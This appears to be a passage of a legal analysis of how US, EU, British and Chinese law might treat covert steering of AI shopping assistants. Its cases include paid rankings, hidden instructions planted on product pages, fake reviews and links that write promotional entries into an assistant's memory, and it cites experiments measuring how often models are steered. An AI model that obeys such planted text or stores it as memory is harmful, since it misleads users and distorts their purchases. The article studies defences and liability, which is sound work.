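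ICLE argues that AI companies exercise similar judgment when they select training material and set policies for outputs. It also cites lower-court decisions that protected search rankings, including one about a Chinese search engine accused of suppressing pro-democracy material. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF add that every useful model reflects choices by its developers, so there is no unaltered version that the FTC could order a company to restore. They also think the draft singles out one side of a political argument because its examples of distortion are "equity" and the correction of "historical injustices".

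*Moody* does not settle whether the First Amendment protects an assistant's answers. The platforms in that case applied written policies on which posts to exclude. Justice Barrett, who joined the majority, asked in a separate opinion whether the protection might weaken when a company leaves such decisions to an AI tool. A provider may have no view on which hotel in Lisbon is best until its model produces an answer. But users have their own right to receive information, and that right does not depend on whether the provider intended a message. A court is therefore likely to apply the First Amendment in some form to most assistant answers.

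The FTC's best reply is that it would hold companies to their own claims, not impose its views. FDD's public comment, *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), argues that the integrity of AI systems has become a consumer protection issue because people use them for financial, legal and medical guidance. Sayyed (2026) agrees that people who make consequential decisions with AI deserve to know when a company has designed it to pursue materially different objectives. But he thinks the FTC has inferred an industry-wide promise from language that is largely puffery, or vague boasting that nobody takes literally.

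Sayyed's distinction seems sound. To decide whether an assistant is "accurate" or "truth-seeking" as advertised, the FTC would have to judge its answers on contested subjects. For that reason, the agency's chairman, Timothy Muris, declined in 2004 to investigate whether Fox News was "Fair and Balanced." But if a provider promises that advertisers do not affect answers, investigators can test that promise without judging the answers themselves.

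A dispute over a book called *The Doctor's Guide* shows how a court might separate an assistant's answers from the provider's claims about how it produces them. The FTC sued the book's publisher, Agora Financial, over a supposed method of reversing diabetes. According to Szóka and colleagues, the court declined to assess the book's medical claims but recognised two misrepresentations in its advertising. One was that the method had nothing to do with diet, when part of it was about changing one's diet. The other was that science had proved it to work in 28 days, when no such test existed. The assistant's answers resemble the book, and the provider's claims resemble the advertising.

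These objections do little to help outside sellers. The provider's answer about mattresses may be protected, non-commercial speech because the provider has no stake in the sale, but the hidden line that influenced it is still the mattress maker's attempt to sell mattresses.

### Why payment is easier to regulate than accuracy

The First Amendment also restricts laws that make companies say things. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court upheld a requirement to disclose that possibility. The government may require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about what it is selling if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome.

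The disclosure "This hotel paid for its place in this answer" fits that description well. It is a fact about a transaction, and the provider knows it and can state it without conceding that its recommendation is bad. The traveller also learns something she could not discover by comparing the answer with a guidebook. Broadcasters have made similar announcements under payola law for decades.

The disclosure in the FTC's draft is harder to defend. To use it, a company would have to tell users that its system puts other objectives ahead of their requests, and so "dispel the notion" that the system aims to give the best answer possible. A developer that trains its model to avoid stereotypes may believe this produces better answers. Saying otherwise would require the developer to take the government's side in an argument. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court refused to apply the lenient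 *Zauderer* test to a California law that made some pregnancy clinics tell patients about state-funded abortions. Public Knowledge and its co-signatories also cite a federal appeals court decision against a rule that would have made companies publicly condemn themselves.

The FTC could answer that its draft offers disclosure as an optional way to avoid a deception charge. The strength of that answer depends on whether the FTC could lawfully bring the charge. The offer is generous if Section 5 clearly prohibits the conduct, as it does when a provider conceals that a hotel paid it. But if the government could not punish the underlying speech, the offer pressures the company to say something it does not believe.

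A payment rule would need a limit, because providers receive money from many companies, including investors, cloud suppliers, business customers and publishers who license their articles. If every such connection required a notice, a recommendation of almost any large software product might carry one, and users would stop reading the notices. It would be better to cover only payments that affect which products appear, where they appear or what the assistant says about them. A provider would then have nothing to disclose about an investor whose products get no special treatment, though the FTC might reasonably ask how the provider knows that they get none.

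Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF suggest requiring companies to disclose their system prompts, the standing instructions given to a model before a conversation begins. These prompts already exist, so companies would not have to write a separate admission of steering. A published prompt would reveal any instruction the provider had put there to favour the hotel chain, but not a three-point bonus in the ranking software or a preference the model acquired in training, so companies would still need to disclose payment separately. The mattress maker's hidden line would not appear in the prompt either, because it enters later with a web page, and the provider may never find out about it.

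## Assistant providers that are fooled by outside text

When the mattress maker's hidden line steers an assistant, the provider earns nothing from the sale and may not know that the line exists. It could still face a claim for endorsing the mattress, which would depend mostly on what it should have known, or a claim for protecting its assistant badly, which would depend on whether better protection was worth its cost. It could also face a claim over the recommendation itself, which would depend on whether the answer counts as the provider's own words.

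### What an endorser should have known

If a court treats the assistant's answer as an endorsement and the provider as the endorser, the provider may be liable under section 255.1(e) of the Endorsement Guides (eCFR, *§ 255.1 General considerations*) for a claim that it "knows or should know to be deceptive".

The FTC's dermatologist is not liable when the drug company withholds an unfavourable study. In another version of the example, the company gives the dermatologist a write-up of a study so flawed that it proves nothing. The dermatologist should have recognised the flaws, so both are liable.

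The mattress maker's page resembles the flawed study because the assistant received the hidden line, and anyone who read it would see an order to rank the mattress first. The five fake supplement reviews are more like the withheld study, because they may contain no sign that one company commissioned them all.

A provider could reply that its software read the page and no employee did. Richard Seeborg, a federal judge in California, rejected a similar argument in *Bouck v. Meta* in March 2026. Investors had sued Meta over fraudulent Facebook and Instagram advertisements for Chinese penny stocks, and Meta said that software had reviewed the advertisements. Seeborg answered that Meta had chosen to use the software and could not claim ignorance because of it. Goldman (2026), in *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, criticises as superficial Seeborg's treatment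 of when a machine "knows" something.

Under the "should know" standard, a court can largely avoid that question and decide only whether a careful provider would have made its software check. Paeng's earbud experiment showed that such checks are feasible for at least some models.

A provider has less excuse for not knowing about a weakness once someone has published it, but how much less depends on how specific the warning is. Every provider knows that models sometimes mistake outside text for instructions. If that general knowledge were enough, a provider "should have known" about every steered answer it gave. Microsoft was far more specific in a February 2026 post. It explained that most major assistants accept prewritten prompts from links, and it listed words that tend to appear in the promotional ones. A provider whose assistant still stored such requests months later without asking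 the user could hardly call the result unforeseeable. A complaint that names the mattress maker's page is more specific still, and a provider that ignored it would have almost no excuse for repeating the recommendation.

Section 255.1(e) also covers endorsers who make claims beyond their own experience. In the FTC's example, a company pays an influencer to try a body lotion, and the influencer announces that it cures eczema. An assistant has no experience of using a mattress, so a literal reading would make its provider liable for almost anything the assistant said about one. Unlike the influencer, though, a provider fooled by outside text never agreed to advertise the mattress.

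That difference weakens the whole endorsement claim, because an endorsement has to be advertising. The FTC does not count a film critic's own review as an endorsement, and a fooled provider looks more like the critic. The provider also has little in common with the agencies and review brokers that the provision on intermediaries covers.

### Weak security as an unfair practice

The FTC has a better theory in its cases against companies that failed to keep hackers out. Hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's systems three times in 2008 and 2009. The FTC said they obtained payment card details from more than 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud losses. The FTC alleged that Wyndham had let its hotels store card details in readable text, allowed easily guessed passwords and failed to use firewalls at critical points. It charged Wyndham with unfairness, and separately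 with deception over a privacy policy that overstated its security.

*Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp* (Ambro, 2015) held that a company can be liable for foreseeable harm even when someone else causes it more directly. The Third Circuit therefore rejected Wyndham's argument that a business does not treat its customers unfairly when criminals have victimised the business itself. In response to Wyndham's warning that the FTC would soon be suing supermarkets over banana peels, Judge Ambro wrote that a supermarket would hardly deserve immunity if 619,000 customers had tripped on its peels.

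The ruling defeats the provider's most natural defence, that the mattress maker fooled it too, but it does not make every successful attack the provider's fault. Under the unfairness test, the court weighs the likely harm against what stronger security would cost consumers. The court also stressed that the FTC had accused Wyndham of having no firewall at critical points, rather than a weak one, and that the company had plenty of warning after the second break-in. It did not decide whether Wyndham's security failed the test.

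A case over a steered recommendation would be harder to win than one over a data breach. A bank can list the fraudulent charges that follow from stolen card numbers, but the shopper's loss is the difference in value between two mattresses, which is harder to measure. The provider could also argue that it lacked fair notice. Wyndham could have read an FTC guidebook on data security and several earlier FTC complaints about similar failings, whereas public warnings about embedded instructions have come mostly from security researchers and bodies such as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre.

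Even if the FTC won, it would have to write an order that a court could enforce. At LabMD, a cancer-testing laboratory, a billing manager's computer ran a file-sharing program against company policy, exposing the personal details of 9,300 people. The FTC ordered LabMD to adopt a security program "reasonably designed" to protect such information, but the Eleventh Circuit threw the order out in 2018. Judge Tjoflat, in *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n*, assumed without deciding that negligent security could be unfair, but objected that the order did not tell LabMD to stop any specific conduct. If the FTC later complained that a measure was missing, one expert could call it essential and another unnecessary, and nothing in the order would help a judge choose between them.

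An order to "protect users reasonably against embedded instructions" would have the same defect. The FTC could avoid it by ordering the provider to ask the user before a prewritten prompt from a link can change saved memory, but sellers can change their methods faster than the FTC can change such a specific order.

Judge Tjoflat also required the FTC to base unfairness on a well-established legal policy, which in LabMD's case he found in negligence law. That may be a problem for the FTC here, since negligence law is generally less willing to compensate purely financial losses than physical injuries.

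### Reasonable protection without a complete defence

Microsoft says its assistant tries to separate the user's instructions from outside content, filters out known patterns of manipulation, and lets users see and delete what it has stored. None of these protections is complete. Filters force an attacker to deceive two systems instead of one, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that any general-purpose agent built on current kinds of language model can be reliably safe. Asking users to confirm sensitive actions helps in theory, but tired users approve things they should not. A single steered answer is therefore poor evidence that a provider was careless.

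The wide differences between models are better evidence because they suggest some providers could do more. Chen and colleagues found that planted material of all kinds succeeded in 31.4% of trials on Gemini 3 Flash and in none on Claude Sonnet 4.6. A regulator might be tempted to make the best result the legal standard.

In the same experiments, when fake authority with supporting citations failed to win a recommendation, it still shifted the answer noticeably towards the seller's claim in 15% of cases. Standing instructions to check sources and look for planted commands made the attempts succeed less often but did not stop them all. A ready-made agent framework called OpenClaw made two models harder to steer, but it made fake institutional sources more effective against Gemini 3 Flash. A court that ordered every provider to install the same defence could therefore make some assistants easier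 to steer.

It would make more sense to require providers to test their own assistants, including the search and memory software around the model, and to act on what they find. The distinction in *Wyndham* between weak and missing protection could set a minimum standard. A provider has left out basic protections if it lets links write to memory without telling users and gives them no way to see what was stored. But it has a good defence if it filters pages, asks users before storing such requests, and still misses a cleverly hidden instruction.

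The security theory is of little use in the seeded-source case. Five fake reviews contain no instruction for the provider to separate or filter out, and the assistant errs by believing bad evidence. Providers can reduce such mistakes, for example by checking whether several sources share an owner, but a court would be judging the quality of the assistant's research more than its security.

### Is a generated answer the provider's own speech?

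If a user sued over the recommendation itself, the assistant's provider might invoke Section 230, which probably protects the sleep forum's owner because someone else wrote the comment. But the provider's own model wrote the answer, and Section 230 covers only information from another "information content provider", meaning anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing it. The mattress maker and the assistant's provider could therefore both be content providers for the same sentence, in which case Section 230 would not protect the assistant's provider.

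*A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions* (Goldman, 2026) describes a ruling that LiveRamp, whose marketplace offered dossiers about people, was responsible at least in part for creating those dossiers. The ruling shows how the definition can cover a company that works with other people's material. An assistant that combines ten web pages into a single answer does something similar.

Former congressman Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230, told The Washington Post in 2023 that the law would be no defence for content that ChatGPT creates, according to the magazine Reason. AI companies may answer that their models only "remix" what other people wrote. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* responds that this argument should fail when the false information did not exist before the chatbot produced it. It also cites law professor Eugene Volokh's point that people also rearrange words they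 have seen before, and are still liable for defamation.

The case for immunity rests on decisions that protected neutral tools. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* relies partly on *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), where the Supreme Court held that Twitter was not liable for an algorithm that recommended terrorist content, because the algorithm treated all content alike. But *Taamneh* was about aiding terrorism, not Section 230, and Twitter's algorithm did not write the posts. Senator Josh Hawley proposed a bill to deny AI companies Section 230 immunity outright, but Senator Ted Cruz blocked it by objecting (Fortune, 2025). Courts usually give failed bills little weight when interpreting existing law.

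Most of this debate concerns falsehoods that a model invents. Volokh warned that immunity for these falsehoods would leave the victim with nobody to sue. This concern is weaker when an outside seller has steered the assistant, because the shopper or a regulator can still pursue the seller if they can identify it.

The strength of the provider's Section 230 defence would vary with the wording of the answer. If the assistant reports that the maker's website calls the mattress the best for side sleepers, it passes on an attributed claim. If it repeats a false statement from the supplement reviews, such as an invented clinical trial, the remix argument is at its strongest because the falsehood existed before the assistant wrote anything. The hidden line is the hardest case for the provider because the model turned a command, "Rank this mattress first", into advice that the maker never wrote.

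### Recent rulings on AI output

*Bouck* comes closest to that last situation. According to the complaint, Meta's advertising software added text and images to the scammers' messages to make them more effective. Judge Seeborg accepted that the software would not have produced this material without the scammers' "inspiration", but he considered it Meta's creation and refused to apply Section 230. A shopper's lawyer could likewise argue that the hidden line only inspired the assistant's answer, and that the answer was the provider's creation.

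On the same day, Seeborg dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, whose plaintiffs alleged that Meta's algorithms had spread fraudulent advertisements. Section 230 barred that claim because the scammers alone had created the content and Meta's tools treated all content alike. The two decisions suggest that a provider may be immune from liability for finding the mattress maker's page but not for what its model writes after reading it.

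*Bouck* is limited authority, however. The lawyers Baran, Kim and Halberstadter note that the judge had to accept the investors' allegations as true and that his decision does not bind other courts. In June 2026 he dismissed the case. He reasoned that if Meta had helped to make the false statements, the dispute was really about securities fraud, and a federal statute barred the investors from bringing it under state law. In July, another judge of the same court agreed with him in two similar cases. The statute would not bar claims by mattress buyers, but it might bar readers of the financial blog from suing as a group under state law over an overpriced fund.

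Seeborg also rejected the argument that Meta's ban on scam advertisements was a promise to keep them off its platforms. If a provider publishes a rule that web pages have no authority over its assistant, a court would probably likewise read the rule as a goal rather than a promise.

In *Starbuck v. Google*, the activist Robby Starbuck alleges that Google's Bard chatbot falsely accused him of sexual assault and associated him with a white supremacist. On July 24, 2026, Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court let his defamation claims proceed. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that she relied on ordinary defamation precedents and left the new questions about AI for later. The decision shows that a company can face a lawsuit over its chatbot's words, but Starbuck says Google deliberately built bias into Bard,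 not that outside text fooled it.

A German court went further. The Munich Regional Court temporarily barred Google from repeating false claims that its AI-generated search summaries had made about two publishers. It held Google directly liable because the summaries were the company's own content, according to the technology policy blog Techdirt. But the summaries made connections that appeared in none of the linked sources, so the court's reasoning would fit less well for an assistant that accurately repeats five fake reviews.

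Two rulings about social media also limit how much Section 230 can protect any company. Massachusetts sued Meta for unfair and deceptive practices, alleging that Instagram's design harmed children. The decision in *Appendix to Extension Application* (2026) holds that Section 230 does not bar the state's claims. A state might similarly challenge the design of an assistant's memory without asking a court to treat the provider as the publisher of any recommendation. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit described Section 230 as a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Mike Masnick of Techdirt objects that the law's main benefit was to end weak cases early. If he is right, even a provider that eventually won could face a long and expensive case.

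A provider that lost Section 230 immunity would not automatically be liable, as the investors in *Bouck* found. The user would still need a valid claim, and the provider could argue that the First Amendment protects advice in which it has no commercial interest.

### Shops and employers that use another company's assistant

Suppose a furniture shop puts an assistant on its website under its own name, using another company's model. The shop sells twelve brands of mattress and lets each manufacturer supply its own product descriptions. One manufacturer hides an instruction to the assistant in a description, and the assistant starts recommending that manufacturer's mattress to everyone.

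The shop faces more legal risk than the model's provider. It is advising customers about goods it sells, so its recommendation is plainly commercial speech, and Section 5 does not require an intent to deceive. Customers expect the shop to promote its stock, but they may not expect that one manufacturer secretly chose among the twelve brands for them.

The shop also has better defences than the maker of a general assistant, because its assistant has a narrower job. In one design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe, a separate model reads each document and may return only something simple, such as a number, and a final step combines the results. A hidden line could still inflate the score of the mattress it accompanies, but it could not affect how the assistant read the other eleven descriptions. The shop could also remove invisible text before any model processes it.

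*Wyndham* is a rough guide to how responsibility might divide between the provider and the shop. Independent owners ran about 90 hotels under the Wyndham name, but Wyndham specified and managed their computer systems, and the FTC sued Wyndham. A provider that controls the model and its safeguards likewise could not shift all responsibility to the shop. The shop would answer for what it controls, including which texts the assistant reads. The order against LabMD would also have required the laboratory to choose capable service providers and require proper safeguards by contract. Although the court vacated that order, it is still a fairly clear hint that a shop should ask its supplier about embedded instructions.

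Courts have begun to face a similar problem in computer crime. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit indicated that when an AI agent gets into a computer system, a person is doing the "accessing" under federal hacking law. Techdirt points out that the difficult part is deciding which person that is.

An employer that gives its staff an assistant is usually a victim, since it buys the software that the steered assistant recommends, but it is no longer just a victim if it passes the advice on to clients. If a financial adviser's assistant has stored a blog as the best source on investing, the firm's clients see only the firm's recommendation, and they pay for its professional judgment. The firm also has ways to detect the steering. Microsoft published searches that companies can run for suspicious links in email and workplace chat, and customers with the right security product can see who clicked.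 A firm that found ten such clicks and never checked those employees' saved memories would find it hard to claim it did not know.

### Would liability shut out honest small sellers?

Some people would prefer strict liability, under which a provider pays for every steered recommendation, however careful it was. Providers are better placed than shoppers to detect manipulation, and strict liability would give them a strong reason to filter it out. But they might filter too much. A small mattress maker with a new website and three reviews can look much like a fake one, and a provider that faced claims only for recommending bad products would find it safest to name famous brands.

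Some evidence supports this worry. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which never fell for the planted brands in Chen and colleagues' main test, also rejected OpenClaw, which is legitimate software, in eight of ten trials that contained no planted material. GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 made the opposite mistake and accepted invented add-ons in 17 of 18 trials where several fake sources recommended them. This side test was small and concerned software, but it suggests that assistants that resist planted material may also reject legitimate products.

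Section 230 may add to the imbalance. A separate provision, subsection (c)(2), protects companies that remove other people's objectionable material in good faith. The same Daily Journal article argues that it would not cover what a model generates. But it might cover a decision to exclude a seller's page. The provider would then have more protection from a lawsuit by an honest seller it excluded than from one by a shopper it misled.

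These invented figures show how strict liability could go wrong. An assistant answers a million shopping questions a year. Each steered answer costs a user $30 on average, and each answer that leaves out a good small seller costs $10.

| Filter | Steered answers | Loss from steering | Answers missing a good seller | Loss from exclusion | Total loss to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | $30,000 | 0 | $0 | $30,000 |
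| Narrow | 300 | $9,000 | 200 | $2,000 | $11,000 |
| Aggressive | 100 | $3,000 | 5,000 | $50,000 | $53,000 |

Under strict liability the provider pays only for losses from steering, so it prefers the aggressive filter, which is the worst of the three for users. The test in *Wyndham* also includes the losses that stronger security causes consumers. Under that test, a provider would do best to choose the narrow filter and would get no credit for going further. The objection is therefore a good argument against strict liability but a weak one against a duty of reasonable care.

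Lawsuits may also threaten providers less than the objection assumes, because a shopper who overpaid by $30 has little reason to sue. According to Gillis and colleagues, five states' consumer laws do not let consumers recover their lawyers' fees, and two states' laws make consumers who lose pay the other side's fees.

An honest seller does not need to give an assistant secret orders, so a provider can use a narrow filter that blocks commands and unrequested changes to memory but leaves product claims alone, however enthusiastic they are. The filter should not discard all hidden text, because websites include hidden descriptions for blind people who use screen readers. It also should not penalize a brand because a hidden line praises it. If the assistant ignores the line and judges the product on the remaining evidence, neither the maker nor a rival posing as the maker gains anything by planting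 it.

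## The same conduct under European, British and Chinese law

In the United States, a case against a covert recommendation depends on showing that someone misled a consumer, made an endorsement or broke a promise. European and British law also require businesses to make their commercial intent clear, and prohibit some kinds of hidden promotion regardless of their effect. Chinese advertising law is stricter about what sellers may claim, and Chinese officials have begun to respond to the sale of planted articles.

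### Hidden commercial intent in the European Union

The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) sets out what member states' consumer laws must prohibit. Under Article 7(2), a business must not hide the commercial intent of a practice if that intent isn't apparent from the context and hiding it is likely to change the average consumer's decision.

This rule fits the button case because the label "Summarize with AI" offers the reader a service but hides that the button also promotes the blog to his assistant. To apply the rule, a regulator would not need to find an endorser, a payment or a false claim about the blog.

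The mattress maker could argue that the commercial intent of a product page is apparent from the context, but the shopper sees only her assistant's answer. The directive covers any act or course of conduct directly connected with promoting a product to consumers, so whether the maker made a visible claim matters less than it does in America. A court would still have to accept that a practice can reach consumers through software.

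The effect on consumers may be harder to prove than in America. The FTC can act when a practice misleads a significant minority, whereas the test under Article 7(2) is whether it would change the decision of an average consumer who is reasonably well informed and observant. In the e-book experiment, most people who had kept a book still wanted it after learning that a chatbot had steered them. A regulator could reply that "decision" has a wide meaning. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2013 that it includes the decision to enter a shop, so it should also include the decision to look at one mattress rather than another.

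The directive does not protect business buyers, because the consolidated text published by the European Union (2026) defines a consumer as a person acting outside his or her trade or profession. The finance chief in Microsoft's hypothetical would have to rely on other laws.

### Promotions that are always unlawful

Annex I of the directive lists practices that are unlawful even if they change nobody's decision. Point 11 prohibits a trader from paying for editorial content that promotes a product unless the content makes the payment clear. This would include a blogger's paid list of the ten best supplements, which the American rule on fake reviews may not cover.

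Payment can include things other than money. In a 2021 case about the clothing retailer Peek & Cloppenburg, the Court of Justice held that free photographs could count as payment if they had a definite link to the article. The FCC made a similar argument about free television footage. Because the European court requires that link, not every free web page counts as a payment.

A 2019 amendment added fake consumer reviews and hidden advertising in search results to the list, as EU Monitor explains. Point 11a, the entry on search results, requires a trader that provides search results to disclose paid advertisements and payments for a higher rank. The directive defines ranking as the prominence given to products, whatever technology presents them. So if a hotel chain pays for first place in an assistant's answer, the assistant's provider probably breaks the law by not disclosing the payment,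 and no survey of travellers' expectations is needed to prove it. The provider's best defence, that a conversation is not a search, is weak when someone has asked for hotels in Lisbon.

Indirect payments can count too. The preamble to the 2019 amendment gives the example of a higher commission per transaction that specifically leads to a better rank. This example could matter for the merchant fees in OpenAI's Instant Checkout. The preamble excludes fees for general services that are not meant to buy a higher rank, so the outcome would depend on why ChatGPT ranked participating merchants higher.

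None of this reaches the mattress maker's hidden line, because the maker paid nobody for its rank.

### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online intermediaries, has the same limitation. Article 3(r) defines an advertisement as promotional information that an online platform presents in return for payment specifically for promoting it. A seller that steers an assistant without paying the provider has therefore not placed an advertisement, so the labelling duty in Article 26 does not apply. That duty also falls on online platforms, so it may not cover an assistant that the law treats as a search engine.

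On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, the first chatbot with that status. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million for ChatGPT's search function, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A “Very Large Online Search Engine” In The EU*. OpenAI has four months to comply with the additional rules, according to Hajdari's *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026). If ChatGPT carries advertisements in the EU, OpenAI will have to keep a public archive of them. That archive should include the hotel chain's paid placement but would not include the mattress maker's line.

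OpenAI must also identify systemic risks from ChatGPT's design and use and take reasonable measures against them, and this duty may do more about outside manipulation. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* adds that OpenAI must submit to annual independent audits and can be forced to give regulators data. Article 34 of the Act includes consumer protection among the relevant interests and requires companies to consider "intentional manipulation of their service". A network like the one Tang and colleagues traced might be a systemic risk, though a single mattress page hardly would be.

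OpenAI would then have to examine the problem before anyone proved that a particular recommendation had cost a shopper money. American law has no equivalent duty. It is uncertain how demanding the European duty will be. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) expect many questions about the designation to be answered only as the Commission supervises the company.

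One of those questions is whether ChatGPT gets any protection from liability for other people's content. The Act protects three kinds of intermediary but, as *Between Search and Platform* (2026) points out, does not assign search engines to any of them. The Munich court treated Google's AI summaries as Google's own content, which suggests that a provider should not count on such protection for text its model wrote.

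### Why the AI Act's ban on manipulation rarely fits

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act could cover covert steering because it prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. But Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the prohibition applies only if three other conditions are also met. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour. It must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. And it must be reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

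The ban does not require intent to deceive, according to DLA Piper (2025). Freshfields notes that significant harm can be financial, but a shopper who overpays $30 for a mattress has probably not suffered significant harm. The reader whose savings go into an overpriced fund has a stronger claim, particularly if he loses money every year until he retires. The ban also covers harm to groups, so a regulator could try adding up many small losses, although lawmakers extended it to groups mainly to prevent discrimination.

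The ban also fits the mattress maker poorly because it applies to those who market, supply or use the AI system, and the mattress maker has only published a page that someone else's system reads. It fits a paid provider better. A company that trained its assistant to push expensive loans while concealing its intent could meet all four conditions. Ordinary personalised advertising would not, since Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* reports that the Commission does not consider it inherently manipulative.

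The Commission also plans a Digital Fairness Act to update consumer law for digital markets. In May 2026 there was still no draft, according to Heuking (2026). Commissioner Michael McGrath said he would propose one before the end of the year (Privacy Laws & Business, *EU proposal on Digital Fairness Act expected by the end of 2026*, 2026). The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so the Act will not apply to any of the four cases soon.

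### Britain's rules and direct fines

Britain kept most of the European rules after leaving the EU and rewrote them in the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*. The unfair-practice provisions have applied since April 6, 2025. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can enforce them without first suing, and can fine a business up to £300,000 or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The FTC could usually threaten the mattress maker with far less for a first offence.

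The CMA's guidance, *Unfair commercial practices* (2025), helps answer the objection that only software read the maker's line. In one example, a clothing supplier sells only to shops and tells them how much recycled material its products contain. The supplier must be accurate because the claim relates to the eventual sale to consumers. A business can therefore break the rules without addressing a consumer, though the example does not settle the question for software, because the shops' buyers are human.

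British law also weakens the blog publisher's defence that the reader could have read the prompt, because the average consumer does not have to research information that a trader has hidden. The publisher could not rely on the popularity of such buttons either. Businesses must meet a standard of "professional diligence", and the CMA warns that a dishonest practice can breach it even when it is common in the trade.

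The same standard could apply to a provider that knowingly tolerates manipulation. The CMA's example is a marketplace that can tell from sales records that certain sellers are businesses but lets them pose as private individuals. A provider would be in a similar position if it knew a group of websites was planting memory entries and kept storing them.

Paragraph 13 of Schedule 20 goes further than the American Consumer Reviews Rule. It prohibits submitting or commissioning a fake review, defined as one that purports to reflect a person's genuine experience but doesn't, and offering traders a service that facilitates this. The supplement company and its agency are clearly covered if their reviews describe invented experiences. A company like Rytr could also be at risk if it offered its review generator to businesses that wanted fake reviews.

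Traders that publish reviews must take reasonable steps to keep out fake ones. This also applies to "consumer review information", meaning anything derived from or influenced by reviews, and publishing includes making it available by any means. An assistant that reads five reviews and reports that customers love a supplement seems to be publishing such information. If a court agreed, the provider would have a duty to look for fakes even though the supplement company had fooled it. The provider could argue that none of these rules apply, because the Act requires the promotion or supply of a product and answering a general question is neither. That argument would be weaker for an assistant with a shopping feature.

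British law is less specific about paid rankings. The Schedule prohibits undisclosed paid editorial content, but unlike the European list it has no separate entry for search results. The CMA might therefore have to show that hiding the hotel chain's payment was likely to change the average traveller's decision. That should not be difficult, since the payment changes which hotel comes first.

The CMA's guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (March 2026) says that a business is responsible for its agent as it would be for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The furniture shop whose assistant followed a manufacturer's hidden instruction could therefore not blame the company that built the model. The guidance also says that a service that uses an agent to find deals should disclose how it ranks them and any links it has with suppliers. A companion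 paper, *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), adds that an agent that steers people in ways that harm their economic interests is likely to be unlawful.

### False statements made to a machine

England, Wales and Northern Ireland also have a criminal law that expressly covers statements made to machines. Under section 2 of the *Fraud Act 2006*, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation, intending to make a gain or cause a loss. Section 2(5) treats a representation as made if someone submits it to a system designed to receive or respond to communications, "with or without human intervention". The Home Office's notes on the Act (2006) give the example of entering a number into a chip-and-PIN machine. Parliament chose broader wording because it seemed artificial to treat a false statement differently when only software receives it.

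The offence is complete when the person makes the representation. If the mattress maker hides a line about a laboratory test that never took place, a prosecutor would not have to show that an assistant believed it or that anyone bought a mattress. This avoids the problem of proof that arises under most of the American theories.

The offence requires a representation of fact or law, though, and "Rank this mattress first" is a command, so the prosecutor would have to find an implied statement behind it. An implied statement is easier to find in the button, because the Act covers representations about the state of mind of "any other person". The link submits the blog's request as the reader's own message, which is arguably a representation that the reader wants the assistant to remember the site. That is false if he only wanted a summary. The publisher would reply that the reader clicked the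 link himself, with the prompt in view.

The mental element will protect many defendants. The seller must know that the representation is, or might be, untrue or misleading. A blogger who installed a free plugin and never read its prompt lacks that knowledge. The seller must also act dishonestly and intend to gain money or property by making the representation, or to cause someone else to lose money or property. The Home Office's notes describe an older test of dishonesty, under which defendants had to realise that ordinary people would think them dishonest, but the Supreme Court rejected that requirement in *Ivey v Genting Casinos* (2017). A marketer who sincerely regards planted memories as clever marketing can now be guilty if ordinary people, knowing what he knew, would call it dishonest.

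Section 7 of the Act makes it a crime to supply an article, including a computer program, knowing that it is designed for use in fraud. This might cover a plugin maker that sold a deliberately misleading button. Both offences carry up to ten years in prison and require proof beyond reasonable doubt, so prosecutors would probably use them only for invented tests or fake investment advice.

### China's response to planted articles

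China's 2023 measures on internet advertising require a prominent "advertisement" label on goods or services whose search ranking someone has paid for, so that people can tell them from natural results. If an assistant's answer counts as a search result, the hotel chain's placement needs that label. The measures also require the label on product reviews, personal experiences and informative articles that promote goods and include a shopping link. An article written for an assistant doesn't need a shopping link, so a supplement company could avoid that rule by leaving it out. The company would still have to meet the general requirement that consumers be able to recognise advertising.

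The Anti-Unfair Competition Law covers conduct that the labelling rules miss. It prohibits false or misleading commercial publicity, as well as helping other businesses produce it by means such as fake transactions. An agency that planted five false reviews could therefore be liable alongside its client. Another provision bars businesses from using technical means to disrupt the normal operation of online services. A provider could invoke it against the mattress maker's hidden line, but would have to persuade a court that an assistant that gives a biased answer is no longer operating normally.

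*On the Economic Law Regulation of Generative Engine Optimization*, by the legal scholar Ge (2026), argues that these existing rules are enough to regulate GEO. Ge divides the practice into four types: improving the sources that assistants read, covering large numbers of niche questions, controlling a company's reputation and intervening in the model. He would judge each by whether it is truthful, transparent, legitimate and proportionate. By that test, an accurate article could still be unlawful if it hid who had paid for it.

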